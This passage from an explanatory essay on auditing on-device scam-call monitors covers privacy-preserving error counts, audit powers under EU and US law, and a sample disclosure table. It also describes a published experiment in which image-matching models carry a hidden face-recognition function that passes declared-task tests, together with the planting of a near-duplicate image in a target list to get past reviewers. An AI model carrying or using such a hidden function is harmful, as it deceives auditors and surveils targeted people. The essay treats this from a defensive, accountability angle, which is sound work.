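The noise affects estimates much more for small groups. The table shows the range in which 95% of estimates would fall. The last row shows the range when a server adds noise to the total instead, with the same formal level of privacy.

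| | All 1,000,000 phones | 1,000 phones in a less common language |
|---|---|---|
| True number of phones with a dismissed alert | 20,000 | 20 |
| Estimate with noise from each phone | 18,300 to 21,700 | −34 to 74 |
| Estimate with noise added to the total | 19,997 to 20,003 | 17 to 23 |

If each phone added noise to its own answer, the count would be useless for the smaller group, which may be the one that most needs checking. Adding noise to the total is far more accurate, but it requires the server to receive the true answers. Google's confidential federated analytics system already processes such answers with open-source software inside protected hardware and shows the company only anonymous totals. Its privacy therefore depends on attestation as well as on the mathematics. In either design, reporting every week would gradually reveal more about each person, so the maker has to limit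 the number of reports.

Even an exact count of dismissed alerts would be a biased measure of the monitor's errors. A victim who trusts the fraudster may dismiss a correct alert by tapping "Not a scam". A user who hangs up on her real bank because of a false alert may never discover the mistake, and many others will ignore alerts without responding. Some of these errors raise the count and others lower it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The count also omits scams the monitor missed, because they produced no alert to dismiss.

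The maker could get better evidence by asking a random sample of users, a few days after a call, whether it turned out to be a scam. By then, some will have spoken to their bank or noticed missing money. To estimate how many scams the monitor misses, the maker would also have to ask about some unflagged calls.

### A second function inside the model

A model could pass all these tests and still do something its maker hasn't disclosed. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, with the kind of software Apple had planned to use for matching photos. They trained ten ordinary models to recognise copies of listed images, and ten others to do the same and also recognise one chosen person's face. The table gives the median results.

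| | Ordinary models | Models with a hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Precision when finding copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photos of the chosen person flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| False positives per million ordinary images | 2,873 | 2,774 |

An auditor who tested only the declared task would see practically no difference in the altered models. Checking for general face recognition wouldn't help either, because they recognised only their target. Jain and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on images with and without faces and saw nothing suspicious.

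The attacker would also have to add an image to the list of illegal images for the target's face to match. Jain and colleagues needed only one. They used photos of dogs as a stand-in for illegal images and altered one so that it looked almost the same but had a hash close to those of the target's face. A reviewer checking the list would see a picture that seemed to belong there.

Tests of the declared task miss the hidden function because they measure a model's behaviour only on the examples they contain. A model has millions of adjustable numbers, so it can learn a response to something rare without changing its other answers. Jain and colleagues don't claim that the hidden function is impossible to find. An auditor who tested the model on photos of the chosen person would notice it quickly, but she would have to know whom to look for.

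The experiment used images, so it doesn't prove that a small language model could hide a second target equally well, but it is a good reason not to rule that out. For example, a scam-detection model might also flag calls that mention a certain clinic, and a test made up of scams and ordinary bank calls would never reveal this.

An auditor can check for the more obvious things that a scam monitor might detect besides scams. She could prepare pairs of innocent calls that differ only in subject, such as an abortion instead of a knee operation, or a protest instead of a concert. If the monitor gives one subject higher scam scores, she should find out why. She could also compare the model with one that another team trained for the same task and examine the calls they score differently. Neither method would reliably find a function that responds to one person's voice or an unusual phrase.

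The best protection is therefore to control where the data goes. Jain and colleagues assumed that the attacker receives the flagged images. If a call monitor sends its result only to the user, a hidden function could interrupt her call with a puzzling scam alert, but it couldn't reveal to anyone else that she had mentioned the clinic.

### Target lists that outsiders can check

Some monitors look for items on a list, which gives an auditor something more definite to examine. The simplest solution is to publish the list. Abelson and colleagues mention that Europol searched for drugs and guns with about 5,000 words in several languages, and anyone could read such a list and object to a word. But fraudsters or drug dealers could read it too, and nobody can publish a collection of child abuse images. Keeping the list secret may not work for long either. *Outside Looking In* (2022) points out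 that a malicious user could discover a list stored on every phone.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed cryptographic methods that let the public check some facts about a secret list. Their system offers three kinds of assurance:

- **Approval:** Outside groups can certify the list, and users can confirm that their phones are using the certified version.
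- **Absence:** The service can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list, without revealing what is. A protest group could check its own poster this way.
- **Notice:** Users eventually learn if the system wrongly flagged their content.

These methods would have made Apple's promises about its photo matching easier to check, but someone has to think to ask about the poster, and the groups that approve the list could be mistaken or under pressure. The attack by Jain and colleagues could also get past the approval step, because the planted picture would look illegal to whoever examined it. The proof of absence might expose the attack if the targeted person asked about photos of herself, but few people would know to ask.

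A scam monitor based on a language model usually has no such list. The closest equivalent is its written instructions, if it has any, such as a description of the kinds of fraud it should flag. A maker could publish these and record every change in a public log. Everyone could then see a new instruction to look for talk of protests. But the published text wouldn't reveal a second function the model had learned in training.

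### Who can demand an audit

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives data protection authorities strong formal powers. They can order a company to provide information, enter its premises and audit its handling of personal data. If a company's processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must assess the risks in advance, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment.

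These powers apply to whoever controls or processes the data. Google could argue that it does neither for calls that stay on the phone, and the user is probably exempt. The regulation only encourages product makers to consider data protection. If Google's argument succeeded, keeping calls on the phone to protect them could also leave the regulator with nobody to audit. The argument is much weaker for messages that go to Google's servers.

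The person on the other end of a monitored call can ask a company for the data it holds about her. But if the phone has deleted everything, the company has nothing to give her, and she still won't know whether the monitor flagged her.

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. Providers of systems for these uses must declare accuracy figures, examine their data for bias and keep technical documentation. Authorities can demand the documentation and test data and, in some cases, the source code. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. They don't cover an ordinary scam monitor, because warning a phone's owner about fraud isn't on the list. But the list does include remote biometric identification, so a monitor that compared callers' voices with those of known offenders,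 as South Korean ones do, would probably count as high-risk.

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which probably include Gemini Nano. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model and request documentation about it. This could help an audit, but the documents would mostly describe the general model and might not include the scam monitor's threshold or false positive rate.

Independent researchers have fewer rights. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but a phone's calling app is neither. Researchers can buy a phone and test it, but they depend on the maker for anything they can't learn from testing.

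American law relies more on what companies promise. The FTC can act against false claims about privacy or accuracy, and it can order companies to answer questions about their practices. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was 53% accurate in tests on general text. The FTC could challenge a misleading accuracy figure for a scam monitor in the same way, but this gives companies no reason to publish accuracy figures, because they can avoid such a challenge by publishing none.

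A regulator could also make an audit a condition of approval, as South Korea's regulator did when it reviewed voice matching before launch. A legislature could require companies to report their error rates. The EU will require this of companies that voluntarily scan messages for child abuse from February 2027, and it could extend the rule to scam monitors.

### A minimum disclosure for a call monitor

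A maker could publish a useful account of its monitor without waiting for such a law. The table shows what a monthly disclosure for an invented monitor might contain.

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Data leaving the phone | A weekly count of alerts with noise added; the maker deletes it after 30 days |
| Version | Fingerprints of the model, threshold and instructions, with the date and purpose of each change |
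| Use | 40 million calls examined; 9,000 alerts |
| Scams caught | 1,240 of 2,000 secret test calls; 900 of them before the request for money |
| False alarms | 2 in 60,000 innocent test calls |
| Groups | The last two results for each language, accent and age group, with the number of test calls |
| Other subjects | No alerts in 5,000 innocent calls about health, politics, religion or trade unions |
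| Recipients | Only the user; no government orders to change this, as far as the law allows the maker to say |
| Audit | Who did it, who paid and what the auditor couldn't examine |
| Complaints | How a clinic or other caller can report that phones keep flagging it |

Outsiders could work out from these numbers that the monitor flagged at most about 1 innocent call in 4,400, even if every alert was false. The test result suggests a false-alarm rate of 1 in 30,000, which would mean about 1,300 false alarms in the month and a precision of about 85%. But the test produced only two false alarms, too few for a reliable estimate. Allowing for chance, precision could be anywhere from about 46% to 98%, so the maker would need a bigger test before advertising the 85% figure.

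The maker wouldn't have to publish the model, the trigger or the test calls, all of which could help fraudsters. Whether to publish the results for each language is a harder decision. Fraudsters could use them to find the language the monitor handles worst, but people who speak that language need to know that the lack of a warning doesn't mean a call is safe. The maker could give a poor result to the auditor at once and publish it after a fixed period, such as 90 days, even if the model hadn't improved by then.
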